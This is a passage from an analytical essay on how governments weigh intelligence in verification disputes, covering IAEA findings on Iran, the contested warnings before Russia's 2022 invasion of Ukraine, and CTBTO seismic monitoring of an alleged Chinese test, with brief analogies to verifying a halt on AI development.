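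Iran never received most of the documents. The agency held much of the material only in electronic form, and the governments that had supplied it would not let the agency give Iran copies. In 2008 inspectors showed some of the documents to Iranian officials, who called them forgeries. Staff also briefed the Board on evidence that Iran could not take away and examine. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, asked the suppliers to let the agency share copies with Iran. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, repeatedly supported him in statements to the Board.

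The suppliers had a reason to withhold copies, since a distribution list or a handwritten note in the margin can show who leaked a document, and that person may still have been in Iran. But the sort of checks that exposed the Niger papers require copies. An accused government is often best placed to run those checks, though it also has the strongest motive to lie about the result.

By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten member states and judged it credible overall. Some of those states may have relied on the same source, as happened with Curveball. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found no credible signs of such activities after 2009. The Board then closed the matter.

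### The archive and the swabs

In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli spies had taken half a ton of documents on nuclear weapons work out of Iran. Israel shared them with the IAEA. That September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asked Iran any questions about them. He also named a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, that he said had held nuclear material. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that it took no information at face value and sent inspectors only where it needed to.

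Inspectors went to Turquzabad in 2019. Iran at first refused to let them into two more undeclared places, Varamin and one the agency calls Marivan. They visited both in 2020, after the Board passed a resolution demanding access. They found particles of processed uranium at all three sites, according to the IAEA (2025). At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground long before.

Inspectors take such samples by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloths. The agency sends the cloths under code numbers to its own laboratory and to others in member states, so that the analysts do not know which country the samples came from. The laboratories can find particles far too small to see and measure the mix of uranium isotopes in each, which shows whether the uranium has been enriched.

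A positive swab is almost fully independent evidence, which a second intelligence service often cannot provide. Forged documents could mislead every ally that read them, but they would not put uranium on a warehouse floor. A negative swab would also have been evidence, though weaker, because people can clean or demolish a building.

Iran disputed this independence. In a note of June 2025, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it complained that the main assessments came entirely from Israeli material. It blamed the particles on sabotage and said its security services had recently found further clues. Sabotage is possible, since people who could remove half a ton of documents from Tehran could presumably also bring in particles. But a saboteur would have needed suitable particles, and Iran's own note mentions that the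 agency had matched particles at Turquzabad to uranium from an Iranian laboratory. Iran answered that it had received no information about this match and offered to supply more details of the sabotage later.

The agency could not tell from the particles whether Iran had used up the material they came from, mixed it with declared uranium or was still hiding it. The particles also could not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. In June of that year, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

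In Syria, uranium particles survived the demolition and burial of the building. A laboratory that deleted an AI model might leave no comparable evidence, so inspectors would have to reach the laboratory before its owner had a reason to delete anything.

### The vote of June 2025 and what followed

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared work, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. He concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018.

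On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, and does not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

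This made the question easier for a state without spies. The government of Ghana or Colombia cannot tell whether a stolen memo is genuine, but inspectors can report firsthand whether Iran let them into a site or answered a letter. The presidents of Mexico and Chile had wanted benchmarks for Iraq in 2003 for much the same reason. A halt agreement could likewise treat a refusal to admit testers as a breach in itself, regardless of the intelligence about the model.

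Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. An operation of that size takes months to plan, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it. But any member that had voted yes to get better inspections saw them stop almost at once. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September. That month Iran and the agency also agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran formally cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

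The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the sponsors of attacking the sites and then using the disruption as a pretext.

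The accusation has some merit, because the United States both bombed the sites and co-sponsored the resolution. But it does not weaken the older part of the case. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan years before the bombing, and the Board had already found Iran's explanations inadequate. A Board member could reasonably accept the older findings and still doubt that Iran was to blame for everything the agency had been unable to see since June 2025.

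The referral has changed little. The Security Council met on 27 October, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors verifying a halt to AI development would also worry about confidentiality.

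At the Board's latest meeting, on 19 November, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is. That could be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025.

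### Who chooses the cases

The developing countries that opposed Blix in 1991 belonged to the Group of 77, which has largely the same members as the Non-Aligned Movement. They feared that the IAEA would become something like Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services, and that this would erode its members' sovereignty. They saw no reason to suspect every country because Iraq had cheated. Many added that the companies and countries that had sold Iraq its equipment were equally to blame.

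Maslov and Ustinov argue that the Board based nearly all its non-compliance findings on intelligence from other states, and that the agency has no clear limits on using such intelligence. Russia has proposed that the staff base a conclusion on such information only if they are ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. Western governments call this micromanagement.

The Russian rule would have helped the undecided members of the Security Council in 2003, who had nobody to question about Powell's sources. But it would also let an accused state's allies try to identify the source, and states would probably give the agency less intelligence as a result. Russia knows this, and it has protected both Syria and Iran. A more modest rule might help dependent states more. The director general could say how many independent sources the intelligence came from and which claims the agency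 had confirmed itself.

Neither rule would answer the most serious objection, that states spy mainly on their adversaries and hand over what suits them. Even if every tip were true, the list of accused states would still be lopsided. Up to 2011 the Board had reported six countries for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was an American ally at the time. But Romania's new government itself disclosed what the fallen dictatorship had done, and Libya confessed in 2003, though after British and American pressure, so selective tips probably don't explain the whole list.

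The Board was more lenient with South Korea than with Syria or Iran. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The tiny quantities and South Korea's cooperation may fully explain that decision, but South Korea was also an American ally. Israel, whose evidence shaped the Iranian case, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has no obligation to declare all its nuclear material to the agency.

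In reply to such objections, Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence services and inspectors need each other, because the services are better at finding the first signs of hidden work and inspectors have the legitimacy to go and confirm or disprove them. At Dair Alzour, for example, commercial satellites had photographed the site since 2001, but the agency had no reason to study a lone building in the desert until somebody pointed it out. The remedy for states sharing intelligence selectively would then be for more states to share it, since nothing stops Russia or Brazil from giving the agency a tip about a country friendly to the United States.

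### Votes and alliances

Diplomats usually leak the Board's totals and the names of the states that voted no. Full lists are rarer.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| Iran, November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | China, Russia |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
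| Iran, November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| Iran, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

*After the 2006 vote against Iran, India abstains on Syria* (Ramachandran, 2011) lists all 17 states that supported the 2011 resolution. Eleven, including the United States, belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with Washington. The other three were Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Cameroon. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Hibbs noted that the Emirates were building a nuclear power programme with help from the resolution's drafters, but said he could not explain Cameroon's vote. The no votes also follow alignments. Burkina Faso and Niger, which opposed the later resolutions on Iran, both have military governments that have moved close to Russia.

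Alliances predicted the votes on Syria rather well, yet the majority was right about the reactor. A vote along alliance lines therefore does not show that the finding is false, nor does it show whether the voters weighed the evidence. Some of the 17 may simply have followed Washington.

Changes over time are more informative, though the votes in 2022 and 2025 are harder to compare because elected members serve only two years. The last three votes in the table don't have this problem, because the same 35 states sat on the Board from late September 2025 until after the referral. From November to the following September, support rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. No realignment on that scale took place in those ten months, so at least four governments changed their votes for some other reason. Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors might have persuaded them, or the sponsors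 might have pressed them harder. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which governments changed their votes and what the sponsors had told them in private.

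## Ukraine 2021–22: a warning that doubters got wrong

In the autumn of 2021 the United States and Britain began telling other governments that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many NATO members and Ukraine's president doubted it until Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. A state that discounted everything American intelligence reported, because Washington had been wrong about Iraq, would have dismissed an accurate warning.

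### What the Americans passed on

In mid-October 2021, President Biden's advisers used intercepts, human sources and satellite images to show him what they believed was Russia's plan. Russia would attack on several fronts in winter, take Kyiv within days and eliminate President Volodymyr Zelensky. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how this intelligence reached other governments. At the end of October, Biden shared some details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Blinken warned Zelensky in Glasgow on 2 November. In mid-November, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members.

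The ambassadors heard a version for allies that left out the most sensitive material. Several asked for more proof and got some. But American agencies rarely share raw intelligence, such as the text of an intercept. The same limit applied to Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who pressed American officials for details that month and got none.

The public claims became more definite over the winter. In December American officials said that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could have up to 175,000 there for an offensive early in 2022. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) notes that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that month that Putin had not yet decided to invade. William Burns, the CIA's director, already thought otherwise after visiting Moscow in early November, according to Jones. On 18 February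 Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and that an attack could come within days and include Kyiv (Michigan Public, 2022). So for most of the winter the doubters were rejecting a forecast that Putin would probably invade. The flat statement that he had decided to came only in the last week before the invasion.

### The same troops, a different conclusion

Hardly anyone disputed that the Russian troops were there. Companies such as Maxar published satellite photographs of them, and amateurs tracked units through social media. For *Blinded by Bias* (2025), Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 senior officials at NATO headquarters and in five Western governments. A French diplomat told them that French military intelligence had seen "exactly the same thing" as the Americans. They also quote a senior German official who accepted that Russian forces were ready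 to invade but said that Berlin interpreted this differently from Washington and London.

France and Germany interpreted Russia's troop buildup as pressure. They were mediating between Russia and Ukraine over the Minsk agreements, the 2014 and 2015 ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine, and thought Putin wanted concessions in those talks. Russia had often used threats and covert force to get its way. Both governments also told NATO in November 2021 that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had assembled. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that his services had expected a conquest to have "a monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options.

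The doubters were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials privately estimated Russian casualties at 300,000. Russia also lacked the troops to hold Ukraine. But the doubters wrongly inferred that Putin saw these problems too, or that seeing them would stop him.

More photographs would not have corrected this mistake, because France could count tanks for itself. It had no independent way to find out what Putin intended, partly because its services had spent years concentrating on terrorism in Africa. American officials say they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, but they were least willing to show the intelligence this gave them. In January new American and British intelligence persuaded French officers that Russia was capable of a large offensive, but not that Putin meant to launch one. According to Gustafson and colleagues,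 French military intelligence accepted the warning only on the evening before the attack, after allies had passed on more intelligence.

Governments judging a halt could divide in the same way. They might see the same data centre and test scores but still disagree about whether a laboratory was about to hand its research over to AI.

### Kyiv's doubts

Ukraine had worked closely with American intelligence since 2014. On 20 November 2021 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February. He added that his service and the Americans had almost the same view of the timing. Budanov's assessment did not persuade President Volodymyr Zelensky.

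Zelensky repeated one of his reasons in an October 2026 interview reported by NV (2026). If Ukraine's partners really knew that an invasion was coming, he said, they should have taken preventive steps and brought Putin to the negotiating table. He had asked them for weapons and for sanctions in advance, and they had refused. A French diplomat made a similar complaint to Sweijs and colleagues, calling it an "inappropriate mix of options" to predict an invasion while ruling out a military response.

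The argument has some merit, since people who expect a disaster usually try to prevent it. But the Americans had other reasons for restraint. They feared war with a nuclear power and expected Ukraine to lose quickly, so their inaction was weak evidence that they doubted their own warning. A source state that announced a dangerous AI capability while its own companies kept training models would invite the same suspicion, which might be more justified in that case.

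Zelensky was also worried about the economy. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", and one set of estimates put the cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion. It is hard to tell from his public statements that winter how much he was playing down the danger and how much he disbelieved it, though he has since said he saw the build-up as a threat.

His calm influenced other governments. Doubters at NATO pointed out that even the Ukrainians were unconvinced, and a French officer gave Sweijs and colleagues the same reason for doubt. Other governments were thus treating statements made partly to prevent panic as the considered judgement of the country that knew Russia best. A delegate who had compared Budanov's statements with Zelensky's would have seen that Ukrainian officials disagreed. According to War on the Rocks, the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, was still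 saying three days before the invasion that an attack was not imminent.

### How much Iraq explains

Some of the doubt did come from memories of Iraq in 2003. A senior French officer told Sweijs and colleagues that officials suspected the Americans of "telling us lies" about having more precise intelligence, and of trying to push France into something aggressive. German officials also remembered Iraq. The historian Beatrice Heuser, who wrote the study's preface, counts this distrust among the three biases that most deserve attention.

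Distrusting a source, however, is different from disbelieving the event. In the earlier odds calculation, distrust reduces how much a report should change the reader's odds, while thinking an invasion would be crazy lowers the starting odds. Suppose one official starts at 10% but distrusts the Americans, so their warning only triples the odds, raising the probability to 25%. Another trusts them enough to multiply the odds by eighteen, but starts at 1% and ends at only about 15%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government that had forgiven the Americans for Iraq could still have been more sceptical of an invasion than one that had not.

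The low starting point seems to have mattered more. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed forecasts by outside experts, who had not seen the secret intelligence. Most of them agreed with Paris and Berlin that a full invasion was unlikely. The experts' main reason was that Russia stood to lose so much. The sceptics included a former American ambassador to Ukraine, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington and the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research. Their arguments were about Russia's interests and did not depend on whether American intelligence was reliable.

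Countries' experiences in 2003 also do not predict well who believed the warning. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), which summarises a *Washington Post* reconstruction, names only Britain and the Baltic states. Sweijs and colleagues have a longer list of governments that thought an invasion likely, including Poland, Romania, Norway, Canada and the Czech Republic. Poland had sent troops to Iraq and still believed the Americans again. Spain and Bulgaria, which had accepted Powell's evidence at the Security Council, were now among the doubters. Closeness to Russia and access to British or American intelligence explain the pattern better.

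Officials' later explanations also warrant caution, because blaming Iraq shifts part of the responsibility for their mistake to Washington. An admission that reflects badly on the speaker is more credible, such as one French officer's remark that there was "a certain naivety on our part" in trusting what Russian diplomats said. Some of those diplomats may have believed it themselves. Zelensky says that Putin assured European leaders the day before the invasion that he had no plans to attack, according to 24 Канал's *Я не думал, что будет полномасштабное вторжение* (2026). Such a denial is almost no evidence of Putin's intentions, since he would have made it whether or not he planned to attack.

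The allies also had more recent reasons to doubt the Americans. Officials had suggested 20 January and then 16 February as likely dates for an invasion, and both passed without one. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in 2023 that the British and Americans had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. An attacker can postpone, so a missed date is much weaker evidence against a plan than it seems at the time.

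CSIS's *Putin’s Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* disputes the judgement that an invasion would be irrational, arguing that the decision was a risky but rational gamble given what was known beforehand. That seems at least half right. By early 2022 French officers expected that Russia could control Ukraine within days if it attacked, which was one of their reasons for not sending weapons. If Putin expected the same, he would have seen much less to lose from an invasion than the French did. They still thought sanctions and casualties would deter him. Driedger and Polianskii, who had also considered an invasion unlikely, conclude that forecasters underestimated both the Russian leadership's appetite for risk and how badly it might misjudge the harm to Russia.

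### What the mistake cost

Ukraine suffered most from the doubt. Its planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, in the east, and took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion. Russia therefore began with a twelve-to-one advantage north of Kyiv, and its assault on Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, came as a surprise. General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had wanted to mobilise faster, but political objections held him back. Kyiv survived anyway, and Russia never destroyed a large part of the Ukrainian army by surprise. Nobody can say with confidence how many lives an earlier mobilisation would have saved.

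Germany offered 5,000 helmets, refused to supply weapons and delayed Estonia's transfer of German-made howitzers, partly because it doubted the warning and partly because it had a long-standing policy against arming countries in conflict. Kahl was in Kyiv when Russia invaded, and German special forces had to get him out. In France, General Eric Vidaud reportedly lost his post as director of military intelligence the month after the invasion over inadequate briefings on the Russian threat.

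Governments that believed the warning could also respond badly. American analysts thought Kyiv could easily fall, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council, Oleksiy Danilov, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* argues that this pessimism limited military aid to Ukraine before the invasion. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

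A government that accepted the whole American assessment would have been right about the invasion but wrong about the war that followed. It would have done better to ask whether the Americans were in a position to know each thing they claimed. They had sources close to the people planning the attack, but no comparable source for how well Ukrainians would fight, which depended on morale and leadership that no war of that size had yet tested.

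Estonia's foreign intelligence service similarly separated military readiness from political intent in its public report that winter. It counted more than 150,000 Russian troops and judged that they would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, needing only a political decision to begin. Estonia watches Russia closely and is not fully a dependent state. But an analyst anywhere could have divided the question this way and advised ministers to prepare once the troops were ready, whatever they thought of Putin's intentions.

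After about a month of briefings, Jones writes, the NATO allies agreed that they could differ over the intelligence but would start planning in case the Americans were right. LRT reports that Sullivan told the doubters Washington would take diplomacy seriously if they took the planning seriously. Germany's preparations were mostly economic, and on 22 February it suspended approval of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. A 15% chance of invasion is too low to justify treating war as certain, but high enough to justify having sanctions ready. A halt agreement could likewise require less evidence for preserving a laboratory's logs and sending for inspectors than for stopping its training, so that governments could take the first steps before settling their disagreement.

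## Nuclear test monitoring: data open to every member state

A government can check an accusation of secret nuclear testing more thoroughly than the Security Council's elected members could check the claims about Iraq in 2003. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The states that signed it jointly fund a worldwide network of sensors, and each is entitled to the raw data.

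By February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. A preparatory body in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the network anyway.

### From the sensor to the bulletin

The finished network will have 337 facilities, and 307 were operating in February 2026, according to Floyd (2026), the CTBTO's executive secretary. It will include 170 seismic stations, which record waves in the ground, 60 infrasound stations, which pick up very low sound in the air, and 11 hydroacoustic stations in the oceans, where sound carries so far that a few are enough. Another 80 stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of these also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples.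 The first three kinds of station can show when and where something exploded, but only radioactive traces can prove that the explosion was nuclear.

The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre processes them. Software compares the signal's strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and logs an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. It then looks for arrivals at different stations that a single source could have produced. After three automatic rounds, analysts correct the list of events and add those the software missed. About 60% of the events in their final bulletin come from the last automatic list.

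The bulletin gives each event's time, place, depth and magnitude. It normally includes an event only if at least three of the network's 50 primary seismic stations detected it, so an event that only one station recorded clearly may be left out.

The analysts do not label any event a nuclear test. The centre can screen out plainly natural events, such as those deeper than anyone could drill, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states. The IAEA's staff, by contrast, told their Board that the building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor. The CTBTO therefore avoids having to accuse its own members, and a government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can redo their work. But each government then needs its own seismologists, or outside ones it trusts.

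### Who can use the data

Members receive the recordings and bulletins through national data centres. Well over a hundred states have set one up, often inside the institute that already monitors earthquakes. The CTBTO gives the centres a software package, "NDC-in-a-box", for viewing and filtering recordings, locating events and tracing radioactive air back towards its source. It also trains analysts and has donated computers to poorer members. The centres hold joint exercises in which they investigate a fictional nuclear test.

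A state with a data centre may still be unable to settle a hard case. NTI's *Building Global Capacity* (2014), a study of how more states could help verify nuclear disarmament, found that most countries had many of the relevant skills but had not organised them for the purpose. It predicted that the shared judgement of trusted countries would be enough for many states. Most governments would probably still rely on such a judgement for a faint signal, though they need little more than the bulletin for a strong one.

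### North Korea, February 2013

On 12 February 2013, 94 of the network's seismic stations and two of its infrasound stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.9 in north-eastern North Korea. Member states received the first automatic data little more than an hour later, before North Korea announced that it had tested a bomb. The waves came from the site of the country's 2006 and 2009 tests, so seismologists could compare the new recordings with the old ones.

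The radioactive evidence came much later, in April, 55 days after the explosion. A station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two forms of xenon in proportions that fitted a nuclear explosion on the day of the test. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia detected lower levels. Like the IAEA's swabs, the xenon was independent of the earlier evidence.

A delegate from Ghana could accept this without trusting American or South Korean intelligence. The stations were in many countries, including some on good terms with North Korea. A forger would have had to make consistent changes to dozens of their recordings, and to those of earthquake observatories outside the network.

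The CTBTO detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a magnitude of only about 4.1. But North Korea announced these tests itself. A state that wanted to hide a test would presumably use a smaller bomb and try to muffle the explosion.

### The American charge against China

In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons but offered no data (official text in DiNanno, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said it had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the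 rock as seismic waves.

On the same day, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, replied that the network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. He added that the network could detect tests with yields above about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The previous October, he had made the stronger claim that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd, 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

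Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details that others could look up. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's main test site, around 450 miles (about 720 kilometres) away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network.

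Floyd then confirmed that at 9:18 GMT that day the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show their cause with confidence. His two statements are compatible, because the network can record an event that doesn't look like a nuclear test. But a delegate who had read only the first statement could easily have thought the sensors had recorded nothing.

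### Reading a faint signal

Each step of one on the magnitude scale means a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the signal from North Korea's 2013 test was more than a hundred times as strong as the one from Lop Nur. The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's bulletin for the surrounding region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

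NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, detected the signal independently. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises its analysis. The compression waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, so it is not conclusive, especially when the evidence comes from a single good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the US accusation.

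The American, Norwegian and CTBTO analyses probably all rely mainly on the same recording, so they are three readings of one piece of evidence. The many reports based on Curveball also shared a single source, but here anyone can see the common origin. A second reading can reveal a mistake in the first, but it cannot add information missing from the recording.

*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (*Science*, 2026) explains that two such jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. The coordinates Floyd published are about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for a blast and the collapse of its own cavity. However, NORSAR warned that nobody could fix the location precisely, so the true distance may be much smaller.

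The yield is just as uncertain. Yeaw estimated it at 10 tonnes, according to Space War, but New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* notes that this assumes a bomb packed tightly in hard rock. A 2012 US National Academies report, cited by Liang, found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a bomb of 200 to 400 tonnes could have looked like one of 10. That fits DiNanno's mention of hundreds of tons, but it assumes that there was a bomb and a cavity.

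Kitov reanalyzed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble those of known earlier events. He found 30 candidate events in an area slightly larger than France, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day that suggest mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as the alleged test, and analysts would still have to confirm the candidates. His work shows that faint jolts are common in the region, so another one is not suspicious in itself.

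The United States replies that this signal did not look like mining. Mines usually fire their charges in sequence, and Yeaw said the signal fitted a single explosion. But a single explosion can also be conventional, and PISM (2026), a Polish institute, mentions a large conventional explosion as a possible source of error. The United States itself set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (The Straits Times, 2026).

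Radioactive xenon could have settled the matter, but neither DiNanno nor Floyd reported any. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day, but that doesn't rule one out, because a government that muffled a bomb would have hidden the surface work too.

PISM also recalls that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists outside the government located the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the Russian test site, and within three months the CIA had accepted that it was not nuclear. Open data corrected the American mistake because the event's location ruled out the test site, which is not true of the event in the Chinese case.

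The United States may know much more than it has published. DiNanno described the Chinese army's intentions, which seismometers cannot record. China also has a motive to test, since it has carried out only 45 known tests, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and is enlarging its arsenal quickly. But the public evidence shows only that the charge is possible. A government that accepts the charge is relying on American intelligence it has not seen, as in 2003 over Iraq.

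### China's answer, and the missing inspection

China's ambassador did not address the charge directly on 6 February. Five days later the foreign ministry called it completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. That motive was plausible, because in October 2025 President Trump had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno brought up China's alleged test to explain what the order meant.

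On 25 February a reporter cited the CTBTO's finding of two small events and asked for a comment. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called the charge groundless but did not say what had caused the events (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). China risked nothing by denying the charge, whereas an explanation backed by mine records or an invitation to visit the site might have been somewhat persuasive.

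The treaty's drafters foresaw disputes of this kind. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), delivered to the Conference on Disarmament, describes sensors as only one of four parts of the system. The others are confidence-building measures, consultations in which a state can ask another to explain an event, and on-site inspections. Formally, none of these three can be used until the treaty is in force. An inspection would then need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. It could cover an area no more than 50 kilometres across, which is too small to include both sets of coordinates that Floyd gave.

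The United States and the state it accuses are both among the nine countries preventing the test-ban treaty from entering into force. In 2025, the United States was also the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Its demand for transparency is hard to take at face value when it opposes the treaty that would provide inspectors.

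By September the two governments were holding confidential talks about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October the United States was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Such visits might well answer the question, but the other 185 signatories would learn only what the two governments chose to tell them.

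Better data might not have changed many governments' positions. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira wrote in April that the non-aligned states were certain not to criticise China on the basis of American claims. These states had also been reluctant to criticise Russia for openly withdrawing its ratification of the treaty in 2023. Doubts about evidence cannot explain that reluctance, so they are probably only part of the reason these states would not criticise China.

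### Could a similar network monitor AI?

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and propose a similar global network for AI. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with whatever developers volunteered. Unusual readings would prompt inspections. Some inspections would be triggered automatically, because they think states seldom demand an inspection of a violator backed by a great power. Automatic triggers would have suited the non-aligned states in 2026, since none of them would have had to accuse China.

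Such a network would be most useful after a halt had begun. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, so the operator of a supposedly idle data centre would have to explain high power use. The trigger finding is harder to establish because it depends on what a model can do. Seismologists can roughly estimate a bomb's yield from its seismic waves, after allowing for the rock, because they have records of many of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. But two training runs that use the same amount of electricity can produce models with very different abilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concede that inspectors would be asking whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

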